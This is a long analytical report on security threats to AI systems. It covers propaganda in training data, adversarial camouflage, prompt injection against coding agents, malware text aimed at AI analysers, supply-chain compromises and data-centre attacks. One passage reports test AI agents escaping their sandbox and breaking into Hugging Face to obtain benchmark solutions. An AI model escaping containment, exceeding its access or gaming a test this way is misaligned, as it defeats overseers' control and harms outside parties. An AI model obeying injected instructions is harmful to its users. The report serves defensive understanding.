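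Together, the audits suggest that chatbots are fairly good at resisting well-known falsehoods but bad at resisting obscure ones. They also suggest that the Pravda network is a small part of the problem, since ISD found only two links to it in 300 answers.

None of them measures what ordinary users ask, but web traffic gives a rough idea. 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* describes an analysis which found that, in the last quarter of 2025, chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sites under EU sanctions. That is very little for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which gets hundreds of millions of views from elsewhere. But Claude alone supplied nearly a tenth of the referrals to News Pravda. These figures leave out people who read an answer without clicking on anything.

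### Other governments' media

Large amounts of state media end up in training data even when nobody is trying to influence a chatbot. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state-owned or state-influenced outlets in FineWeb, a public collection of training text. American outlets such as Voice of America supplied the most pages in English, with 15.7 million, compared with 8.3 million from Russian outlets and 2.4 million from Chinese outlets, which ranked tenth. Such articles can affect a model even though their presence is not evidence of grooming. Waight and colleagues, cited in the paper, gave models extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media and found that the models became more favourable to the Chinese government.

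State media make up well under 1 percent of the English pages. In Uyghur they make up 17.8 percent, and more than half of those pages come from government-controlled outlets rather than independent public broadcasters like the BBC. Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest increase to publishers blocking AI companies' crawlers, which independent broadcasters do much more often than government-controlled outlets.

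Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Access to state media made the answers less accurate in 8 of 16 set-ups and more accurate in 2, whereas access to Wikipedia nearly always helped. The comparison is biased toward Wikipedia because the researchers defined accuracy as agreement with it. The models were also old ones, such as GPT-4o. A more useful result is that models gave more consistent answers across languages when they searched the media of every country with a claim, instead of just one.

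A model's national origin does not reliably predict its answers. The Russian company Yandex's assistant supported Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian-language answers, according to Centrum.cz. But in *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open models adapted for local languages and found that the one made for Russian speakers rejected Russian disinformation most firmly. The one made for Ukrainians resisted it least when asked in Russian.

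### What developers and search companies have done

Some developers try to keep propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, and filtered the remaining Russian text by topic.

In one small test, blocking sites at the retrieval stage hardly changed how often a chatbot agreed with a false claim. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The likely explanation is that the same claims also appear on sites that nobody has listed. For example, ISD saw ChatGPT cite an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani website had reposted.

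Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources in ISD's test and sometimes declined to answer biased or malicious questions. But refusals can also block legitimate questions, such as a journalist's request for evidence of forced conscription in Ukraine. ISD would accept labels that tell the user who owns a source. It also wants the European Commission to clarify how EU sanctions on Russian media apply to chatbots that cite those outlets. Google already warns users about data voids for some searches, but Alyukov and colleagues say that these warnings are inconsistent and that little is known about whether chatbots pass them on.

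Developers can also act against the people who write the propaganda. In August 2026 OpenAI blocked accounts that it thought very likely belonged to operators in Russia. According to *OpenAI has blocked Russian network that was using ChatGPT to spread disinformation*, one of them had used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). NDR found a channel of that name among the sources of the German Pravda site. If it is the same channel, the Pravda network was republishing propaganda written by one chatbot, and other chatbots cite that network.

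## Fooling AI systems while they are in use

Attackers use adversarial examples to make a finished AI system misread its input, and prompt injection to make it obey commands hidden in that input.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an input x that a model correctly labels y, and searches for a change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

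Here f is the model, L measures its error, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any one pixel. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on a fixed set of images, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error.

The simplest kind of model, a linear classifier, multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a total above zero means "aircraft", the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of a bomber scores 1.5. The attacker sets ε at 0.02, darkens every pixel with a positive weight by that amount and brightens all the others:

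1.5 − (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02) = −0.5

The classifier now misses the bomber, although no pixel has changed by more than 2 percent of the brightness range and a person would hardly see the difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02.

Modern vision models behave almost linearly for very small changes to an image, and anyone who has the weights can calculate which way to change each pixel to fool the model. An attacker without the weights can work out the changes on a substitute model, and these sometimes fool the real one too. A military could use stolen drone vision software to design such attacks.

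The attack depends on a close match between the changes and the weights, which is hard to maintain outside a computer. When the camera moves closer or turns, or the light changes, the pattern falls on different pixels or appears at a different brightness. In the example, the attacker needs to shift the score by 1.5 and can shift it by at most 2, so the attack fails if more than a quarter of the changes stop having any effect. Paint and printers also cannot reproduce such fine differences reliably. Researchers address these problems by searching for a pattern that works on average over many simulated distances, angles and kinds of light, and by concentrating large changes in a small area, like the stickers on the altered stop signs. People can easily see such a pattern, but this matters less if the weapon chooses its target without a human watching.

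### Tyres, stripes and painted bombers

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with tyres laid on its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Pictures of other tyre-covered aircraft followed, and by October 2024 the bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to a Barents Observer report relayed by DroneXL (2024).

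Observers have had to infer why Russia put tyres on its aircraft. Some thought the tyres gave physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues instead that they protect against missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored data, such as the Storm Shadows that Ukraine had received. Tyres could break up the aircraft's outline or heat pattern enough to spoil the comparison.

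The article treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. Moore said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. But in the transcript of the event, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she gives this as a "classic unclassified example" while arguing that soldiers need to retrain models quickly. In that passage she does not name Russia or any weapon, or report that a missile missed. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse vision software, but weaker evidence of why Russia put them there. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone itself called their effectiveness unknown.

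Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine, with a fake tower, at a naval base. Some of its Black Sea warships have new paint that seems meant to disguise their shape. Ukraine has used even more physical decoys. But a decoy that fools a passing drone may not fool an opponent who can watch for longer. In August 2024 General David Allvin, the head of the US Air Force, said an inflatable fighter would no longer convince anyone and decoys needed to imitate a real aircraft's signature and the routine around it.

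In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over nearly every surface, including the wheels. Pro-Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance systems of Ukrainian drones. James Patton Rogers, a drone specialist at Cornell University, thought this was almost certainly the aim, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the trucks no longer look like the images on which the classifier was trained. Nothing suggests that the painters designed the pattern to fool a particular model.

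The stripes make a truck far more conspicuous to humans, who still control or supervise many of the drones that use AI. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, adds that the stripes may not fool infrared cameras, and that engineers could train a drone to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the result depends on the quality of the sensors and software, and on whether the paint also hides the truck's heat. None of these accounts describes a strike that failed because of the stripes. However, Ukrainian forces say they keep adapting to new Russian camouflage, which suggests they consider it at least a nuisance.

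Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until engineers have retrained the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. The outcome then depends on which side can change faster. Moore complained that if an update takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. To speed up retraining, Central Command held a competition for tools that would let users with little or no programming skill label new images and retrain a model. The command received about 100 entries and chose five for testing.

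### Military research on attack and defence

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concedes that nobody knows how serious the problem is on a battlefield. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data completely and can see inside the model, so DARPA warns that the results may not carry over to military operations. In March 2025 the agency asked industry to help it find out through a programme called SABER. At the time there was no way to assess the AI systems that the military had already deployed, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

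DARPA's SABER programme deals with deliberate attacks on AI systems, including poisoned data, stolen models and physical patches that make a system overlook an object. DARPA's *SABER* explains that a lot of earlier work on reliability dealt with natural changes, such as surroundings that differ from the training data. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), also from DARPA, limits the exercises to systems that recognise or classify things and excludes language models. It also counts tampering with the computer on which a model runs as a valid attack, which an opponent may well find easier than designing a patch. The programme is defensive, but a technique that defeats an American vision system in an exercise could be useful against someone else's.

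### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection can require no mathematics, because the attacker can write to the model in plain words. Suppose an AI assistant reads a user's email and can send replies. A stranger sends a message that includes an instruction to forward the latest invoices. If the assistant follows it, the attacker gets the invoices without breaking into anything or needing the user to click a link. An agent that browses the web faces the same risk from every page it reads.

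Coding agents are especially exposed because they read a lot of text by strangers, run commands, and often have access to a developer's passwords and keys. In June 2026 Mozilla researchers built a code project that contained no malicious code, only ordinary-looking setup instructions. An agent that followed them and then handled an error the researchers had planned would fetch a program from the attacker's server and give the attacker control of the developer's machine, according to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026). Checking the project's files beforehand would not have revealed the program, because it was still on the attacker's server.

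The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, demonstrated an attack on people who use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to check somebody else's software for security problems. The agent works in a mode in which it runs commands it considers safe without asking. Text in the project presents a malicious script as part of the routine checks, and the agent runs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that this succeeded with several current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the attack would succeed against different projects and settings.

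### Malware written for an AI reader

Security analysts increasingly use language models for the first check of suspicious files, so malware authors have begun to include text aimed at those models. The first known case, a prototype named Skynet, was reported in 2025. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes text in the program meant to make an AI tool classify it as harmless. The attempt failed on the models Check Point tested. Nobody has linked Skynet to a government, and PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection* lists its author as unknown.

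SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program with a claimed state link that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers and lets its operator run commands on them. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, a full disk, exhausted memory and repeated failures, formatted to look as if they came from the analyst's own AI tool. They are apparently meant to make the model give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. This is cleverer than Skynet's plain request, because it could work even if the model doesn't classify the file as harmless.

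SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, places the program "with high confidence" in a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Its evidence is that Apple's detection rules put the program in a family that SentinelLABS already associates with North Korean operations, along with a related sample. This evidence links the program more strongly to known tools than to a particular government office. SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the fake messages work. Conventional scanners on VirusTotal, a public service for checking files, had not flagged the program, but they don't read such messages, so that result doesn't show whether the messages work.

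Criminals have fooled AI tools in real operations, according to Google. It found that a group called TeamPCP put text about biological and nuclear weapons into its code so that an AI scanner's safety rules would make it refuse to examine the file, ynet reports. TeamPCP also altered the descriptions of software packages so that AI assistants recommended malicious ones, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The group works for money, and neither report connects it to a state.

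### Attacks on coding assistants

North Korean hackers have attacked software developers for years, mostly to steal cryptocurrency, and some of their recent operations involve AI coding tools. In November 2026 Google described attacks on cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe by a group it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Fake recruiters with AI-generated profile pictures invited employees to online meetings and persuaded them to run a supposed diagnostic script, according to KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026). After the hackers reached the firms' internal code, they edited a settings file so that Claude Code would download malware whenever a developer started it there.

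The hackers fooled the employees and then changed a file, and Claude Code did what its settings specified. This was not prompt injection, because the attack did not depend on a model misreading anything. The headlines' description of it as an attack through AI is true only in a narrow sense. The attribution is tentative, since EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) calls the group "suspected" North Korean.

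An earlier case is even less clearly about AI. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hackers persuaded a developer to download an archive for a supposed joint project. Investigators linked the hackers to North Korea with moderate confidence. The developer opened the archive in an AI-assisted editor and eventually ran the malicious code inside. The intrusion succeeded, but nothing in the account indicates that the editor's AI was deceived or even involved.

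A file found in a computer's Downloads folder in October 2026 was a real attempt at prompt injection. It contained written instructions meant to make Codex install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) credits the discovery to the security company Forever Security and does not mention state involvement.

### Why there are so few confirmed cases

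No public case shows a state-backed group successfully using prompt injection against a real victim, and none shows an adversarial pattern defeating a weapon in combat. This may be partly because such attacks are still rare. Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by state-type groups in the last quarter of 2025, according to iAfrica's summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). But Google can't see every attack on its competitors' products, and the North Korean-linked program with the fake messages appeared only months later.

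Secrecy matters most for weapons. If a missile hits an outline painted on tarmac, the side that fired it won't want to reveal the weakness, and the other side won't want to prompt a fix. Attempts that use malware are more visible because samples end up in public collections, where anyone can read the text inside. But the successes would occur inside a defender's private tools. If a fake "disk full" message made a model stop work, the stoppage would look like an ordinary software fault, and the analyst might just restart the model.

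For coding assistants, the best-supported explanation is that hackers have easier methods. Several North Korean-linked campaigns send developers a test project as part of a fake job application. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked Hackers Target Developers via Malicious VS Code Projects* (2026) describes how the project's settings make a widely used code editor run malware once the victim opens the folder and agrees to trust its author. In a similar campaign, suspected North Korean hackers sent more than 250 emails to people at nearly 100 companies in six weeks, according to SC Media's *Suspected North Korean actors use fake ‘coding assignments’ to steal crypto* (2026). Cursor, one of the editors they targeted, did not ask for permission. A settings file is also more reliable than a hidden instruction, which may fail with the next version of the model.

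These methods only work if a person opens the folder or runs the script. As companies let agents fetch and run outside code unattended, hackers will have fewer such people to deceive and more reason to try to deceive the agents instead.

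## Attacks on software suppliers, cloud services and data centres

Hackers who send fake test projects to developers have to deceive each victim separately, but hackers who take over a widely used package may need to deceive only one person, because other people's machines download and run the next update automatically. Taking over a package is an attack on the software supply chain, meaning the outside code, tools and services that a developer's software depends on. AI companies use many of the same packages as everyone else.

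### From one maintainer to everyone's machines

Axios (unrelated to the news site) is a free JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers get it from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. Its current version line typically has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Google's security researchers.

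In March 2026 hackers targeted the package's lead maintainer, whose own account Solar Designer (2026) reproduces in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what were probably fake profiles of its staff. In a video meeting that several people appeared to attend, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date. They installed the missing item, which gave the hackers control of the computer and access to the npm account.

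| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The hackers publish a harmless new package, plain-crypto-js |
| 31 March, 00:21 | They publish a poisoned version of Axios, 1.14.1 |
| About 01:00 | They poison an older version line too. Outsiders notice and post warnings, which the hackers delete from the maintainer's account |
| 01:38 | Another Axios developer alerts the community and contacts npm |
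| 03:15 | npm removes the poisoned versions |

The hackers only added plain-crypto-js to the list of packages that Axios needs, so anyone who reviewed Axios's own code would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft (2026) explains that the harmless first version of plain-crypto-js gave it a publishing history, which made it look less suspicious. The second version contained a script that npm runs during installation.

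The rest of the attack required no mistake by the victims. A developer, or an automated system that builds software, used npm to install or update a project. Many projects accept any newer version of a package within a certain range, so npm installed the poisoned one. The script then identified the operating system, downloaded a backdoor program for Windows, macOS or Linux, and deleted itself. The backdoor contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds for commands. The hackers could use it to list files and run programs, and so get any passwords and access keys on the machine. With those keys, they may be able to enter a company's cloud servers or poison the packages it publishes.

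The poisoned version was available for just under three hours. Axios gets 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.7 million in that period. Fewer machines than that must have been infected, because projects that specified an exact version kept getting the safe one, and an automated system may download the same package many times.

### The case against North Korea

Larsen and colleagues attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group with ties to North Korea that hacks for money. The backdoor was a new version of one the group had used before and stored files in the same places. Its control server had also received connections from a VPN address the group had used. Microsoft found that the account behind plain-crypto-js was associated with servers of Sapphire Sleet, its name for a group that overlaps with UNC1069 and that it calls a North Korean state actor. VPNCentral's *North Korea-linked hackers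 likely used the Axios npm compromise* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, with only moderate confidence, also blamed a group that Microsoft considers to overlap with Sapphire Sleet.

Three companies agree on roughly who carried out the attack. Their findings are not fully independent, since they concern the same malware and servers, and they do not show who ordered it. But the attribution is firmer than most attributions of attacks on AI companies. According to Microsoft, this group also mainly steals cryptocurrency, so any AI companies it hit were probably not its main target.

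In June 2026 the group attacked a supplier much closer to AI, according to Microsoft (2026), which attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence. The hackers took over the account of a maintainer of Mastra, a free toolkit for building AI agents, and poisoned more than 140 of its packages. They again published a harmless package first, this time an imitation of a popular date-handling tool. They added malicious code to it 18 hours later and released the poisoned Mastra packages 19 minutes after that. Microsoft became suspicious because an automated system had published all earlier versions of the main Mastra package, but somebody had published the new version by hand from an anonymous email address.

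The malware looked for 166 cryptocurrency wallets in victims' browsers, which suggests the hackers wanted money here too. But they also took direct control of some valuable machines. The same access could have let them copy an AI developer's source code or use its keys to cloud services.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was one of the companies that ran the poisoned Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that an automated process for preparing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran version 1.14.1. That process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign the ChatGPT desktop app, the Atlas browser and its Codex coding tools. Macs use the signature to check that a program comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT.

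OpenAI concluded that the hackers probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available to the process. It replaced the certificate anyway, and Mac users had to update their apps by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software or compromised its intellectual property. OpenAI hired an outside forensic firm, but the published conclusions are OpenAI's own.

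The cause was a configuration mistake. The process did not fix the exact version of a tool it used and set no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out the poisoned version of Axios, which npm removed within three hours.

OpenAI was still introducing such a minimum in May, when two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings picked up malware through TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that this time the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI also replaced signing certificates for several kinds of device, because the affected repositories contained them. OpenAI does not name a culprit, so the case is not evidence of state action, although it gave the attackers more than the Axios attack apparently did.

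A minimum age for packages delays urgent security fixes unless somebody makes an exception for them, and it works only if someone notices a poisoned package during the wait. In the two attacks attributed to North Korea, outsiders spotted the Axios attack after about 40 minutes, and Microsoft's monitoring picked up the main Mastra package eight minutes after its release.

### Platforms that host models

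Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing open models and datasets. An attacker who gained full control of such a site could replace a popular model with a backdoored copy, and companies would install it themselves. The site also stores private models and data, along with keys to its customers' accounts. It is hard to defend because it has to accept files from strangers and process many of them automatically.

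In July 2026 an intruder got in through this automatic processing. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder took over the machine, collected several credentials, spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software packages were clean.

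AI agents run by OpenAI, not a government, carried out this attack. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, the company could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own five days later. It had been testing several models' hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a server that stored copies of public packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to work their way onto the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark and broke in to get them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model for internal use only was mainly responsible.

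The breach shows that an uploaded dataset could give an intruder a way into a platform's internal servers, but not that the intruder could have altered a public model without being caught. It also confirms that skill is a poor sign of state backing, since a test that went wrong produced a large operation using previously unknown flaws.

Hugging Face had trouble investigating the attack with commercial AI models because their safeguards blocked the attack commands it needed to analyse. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu.

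### Power, cooling and scarce parts

A saboteur can also attack the buildings where AI models run. An AI data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the chips have to shut down soon after the cooling fails, even if the power stays on. Operators install backup generators and spare pumps, but they cannot keep a spare of everything. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Gladstone AI's study of data centre security, reports that many critical parts are on back order for years. If a saboteur destroys one of these parts, the length of the outage may depend more on the wait for a replacement than on the repair work. China makes many of the parts, and Harris and Harris expect it to delay deliveries in a race for advanced AI.

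The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the US government has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. RAND's security levels don't make up for this, because they cover the theft of model weights and not sabotage.

Harris and Harris claim that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. The claim is based on spoken estimates from two unnamed people about a single site, which Harris and Harris toured in November 2024 with a team that included former special forces operators. One operator said that a strike on a key component could cost less than $20,000 if the attacker had all the necessary parts. When they asked the site's head of security how long it would take to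 recover, the answer was "A year? Six months at least." Elsewhere, they give the budget as $20,000 to $30,000.

The published report blacks out both the component and the method, so outside engineers cannot check the estimate. According to the report, simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

Comparing $20,000 with $2 billion also exaggerates the damage, because the attack would disable the site temporarily rather than destroy it. If the owner spreads the cost of the site over five years, an outage of six months to a year wastes $200 million to $400 million. That is still at least 10,000 times the supposed cost of the attack, so the argument would hold even if the estimates were off by a factor of ten.

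The authors also told TIME about two real incidents. One was the theft of intellectual property mentioned earlier, and the other was an attack on a particular component that would have knocked the site offline for months if it had succeeded. The public account again gives no names. The authors say that the full report circulated in the White House, so officials may be able to verify the incidents, although the public cannot. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

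Some of Gladstone's other claims go further than its public evidence. The report states that China's Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer. It relies heavily on anonymous interviews. The public cases it cites include the phishing of OpenAI employees and Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which show that such companies are targets but not that Chinese intelligence is inside all of them.

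### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's facilities.

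Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that customers can spread a service over several and keep it running if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region offline. Customers who relied on those two zones to back each other up lost both. The outage affected storage, databases and rented computing power, and *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports disruption to banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

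404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported at the time that firefighters had to shut off both the main supply and the generators at the first site that Amazon said was damaged, so backup power could not keep it running. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that fire suppression also caused water damage at some sites. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, and its services in the region were still disrupted on 11 March, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

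The same article says Iran's Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because of its work for the American military. The military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The attack shows a state at war will target cloud computing. It is much weaker evidence that states would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it pulling ahead. These sites served banks and delivery apps, and there is no sign that Amazon was training a frontier model there. The attack doesn't test Gladstone's $20,000 estimate, but it supports the point that physical damage takes a long time to repair.

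### The attacks on DeepSeek

China has also made accusations. DeepSeek restricted new registrations on 27 January 2025, as its app topped Apple's American download chart, and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, described floods of traffic from many machines, which can overload a service without breaking into it. It said that two botnets, or networks of hijacked devices, joined the attack on 30 January. Chinese state media also reported QiAnXin's finding that attempts to guess passwords had come from internet addresses in the United States.

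An American IP address does not show who controls a machine, and one of the botnets, RapperBot, was for hire, so a customer of any nationality could have ordered the traffic. In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged a man from Oregon with running it. DeepSeek did not publicly accuse a government, and no public evidence shows that the American government was involved. A sudden rush of genuine users may also have caused part of the disruption.

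The attack inconvenienced people who wanted to use DeepSeek's own service. It could not make the model unavailable to everyone, because DeepSeek had published the weights and other companies could run the model on their own servers.

### Hidden controls in hardware

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in advanced chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

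Locating a chip requires much less than controlling it. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check doesn't let anyone read the chip's data. Shutting the chip down remotely would need a separate mechanism, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one in the H20.

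China had some reason to be suspicious. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. But the trackers were separate devices, not hidden functions inside Nvidia's chips. The Chinese government also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a motive to raise doubts about the H20 whether or not it believed them.

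Harris and Harris make similar accusations against China. They write that back-door electronics are "known" to have been found in Chinese-made transformers, but their linked source is a story from CBN, an American Christian broadcaster. They also worry about the small control chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. They say one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these chips and is probably a target for Chinese spies, but the published report gives no example of a tampered chip.

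Suppliers cannot easily disprove suspicions that their AI chips contain hidden controls. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and updates can change its built-in software, so even a thorough inspection that found nothing could not rule out a hidden control.

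## Live impersonation with fake faces and voices

The hackers who poisoned Axios began by deceiving its maintainer in a video meeting. Other impostors use AI to change their face or voice during a call. North Korea is the best-documented state user of these tools, which it uses mostly to get money.

### Swapping a face and cloning a voice

Live face-swapping software finds the operator's face in each frame of video and tracks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, to work out the angle of the head and the expression. A neural network then generates the new face with the same angle and expression. One photograph of the new face can be enough, because another network can reduce the face to a list of numbers that describe its features. The software adjusts the colours, blends the edges of the new face into the operator's head and passes the result to a virtual camera, a program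 that Zoom or Teams treats as an ordinary webcam.

To show 30 frames a second, the software has to do all this within 33 milliseconds for each frame. If it needs 50, the picture drops to 20 frames a second. Even a smooth picture can arrive late, because each step adds some delay. If the picture reaches the call 200 milliseconds after the sound, the lips trail the words. The operator can delay the sound to match, but then every answer also comes later.

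Most visible errors appear when something disturbs the tracking or the blending. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that rapid head movements disrupted the tracked points and that the software could not properly redraw a face behind a passing hand. Sudden changes in lighting caused visible errors around the edges of the face. Passing a hand over the face seemed to be the most effective way to expose a swap.

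Unit 42 also tested how hard it is to make a live fake. One researcher with no image-editing experience made one for job interviews in 70 minutes, using a five-year-old computer, free tools and pictures of people who do not exist. Setting up the virtual camera took the longest. The test shows that a passable fake no longer requires much skill or money. Unit 42 does not report trying the fake on interviewers, so the test doesn't show how often one would get past them.

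Voice cloning also starts with a sample, which software reduces to numbers that describe how the speaker sounds. In 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that needed only three seconds of speech. A text-to-speech program can then read typed words aloud in the cloned voice. That works well for a voice message, but in a conversation the operator would have to type every answer. Voice conversion instead turns the operator's own speech into the target's voice while they talk. It processes sound in short stretches, and longer stretches tend to improve quality but add delay. A voice changer is simpler because it only has to make the operator sound different, not like a particular person.

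### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Korean programmers are thought to work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. On 31 July 2026, the United States and ten allies warned that the wages help pay for North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, according to The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026). The scheme counts as state-backed because investigators believe the 313 General Bureau, part of the state department responsible for weapons production, runs it, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Joint Advisory Ties North Korean 'WaterPlum' Group to 30,000 Infected Devices*. Individual cases are less certain, and Norway's security police, for example, refer only to "likely" North Korean workers at Norwegian firms.

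A worker first needs an identity, which may be stolen, bought or invented. The Hacker News' *DPRK Operatives Impersonate Professionals on LinkedIn to Infiltrate Companies* (2026) describes how some now apply under the names of real professionals, using those people's own LinkedIn accounts with verified work emails. The workers then apply in bulk. The security company Recorded Future found that a group it calls PurpleDelta had created at least 22 personas and sent up to 60 applications a day. ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* reports that in interviews the group's operators pasted the transcribed questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, sometimes including the mistakes. The group appears to have got into at least ten organisations.

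The new employer sends a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. A helper there keeps it on, often alongside many others in a "laptop farm", and the worker controls it from abroad, so the company sees a local internet connection. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian who had helped the scheme. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Moves to Forfeit $15M From NKorea Hackers* (2025) reports that their frauds affected more than 136 American companies and brought North Korea over $2.2 million. That is about $16,000 per company, which suggests many of the jobs did not last long.

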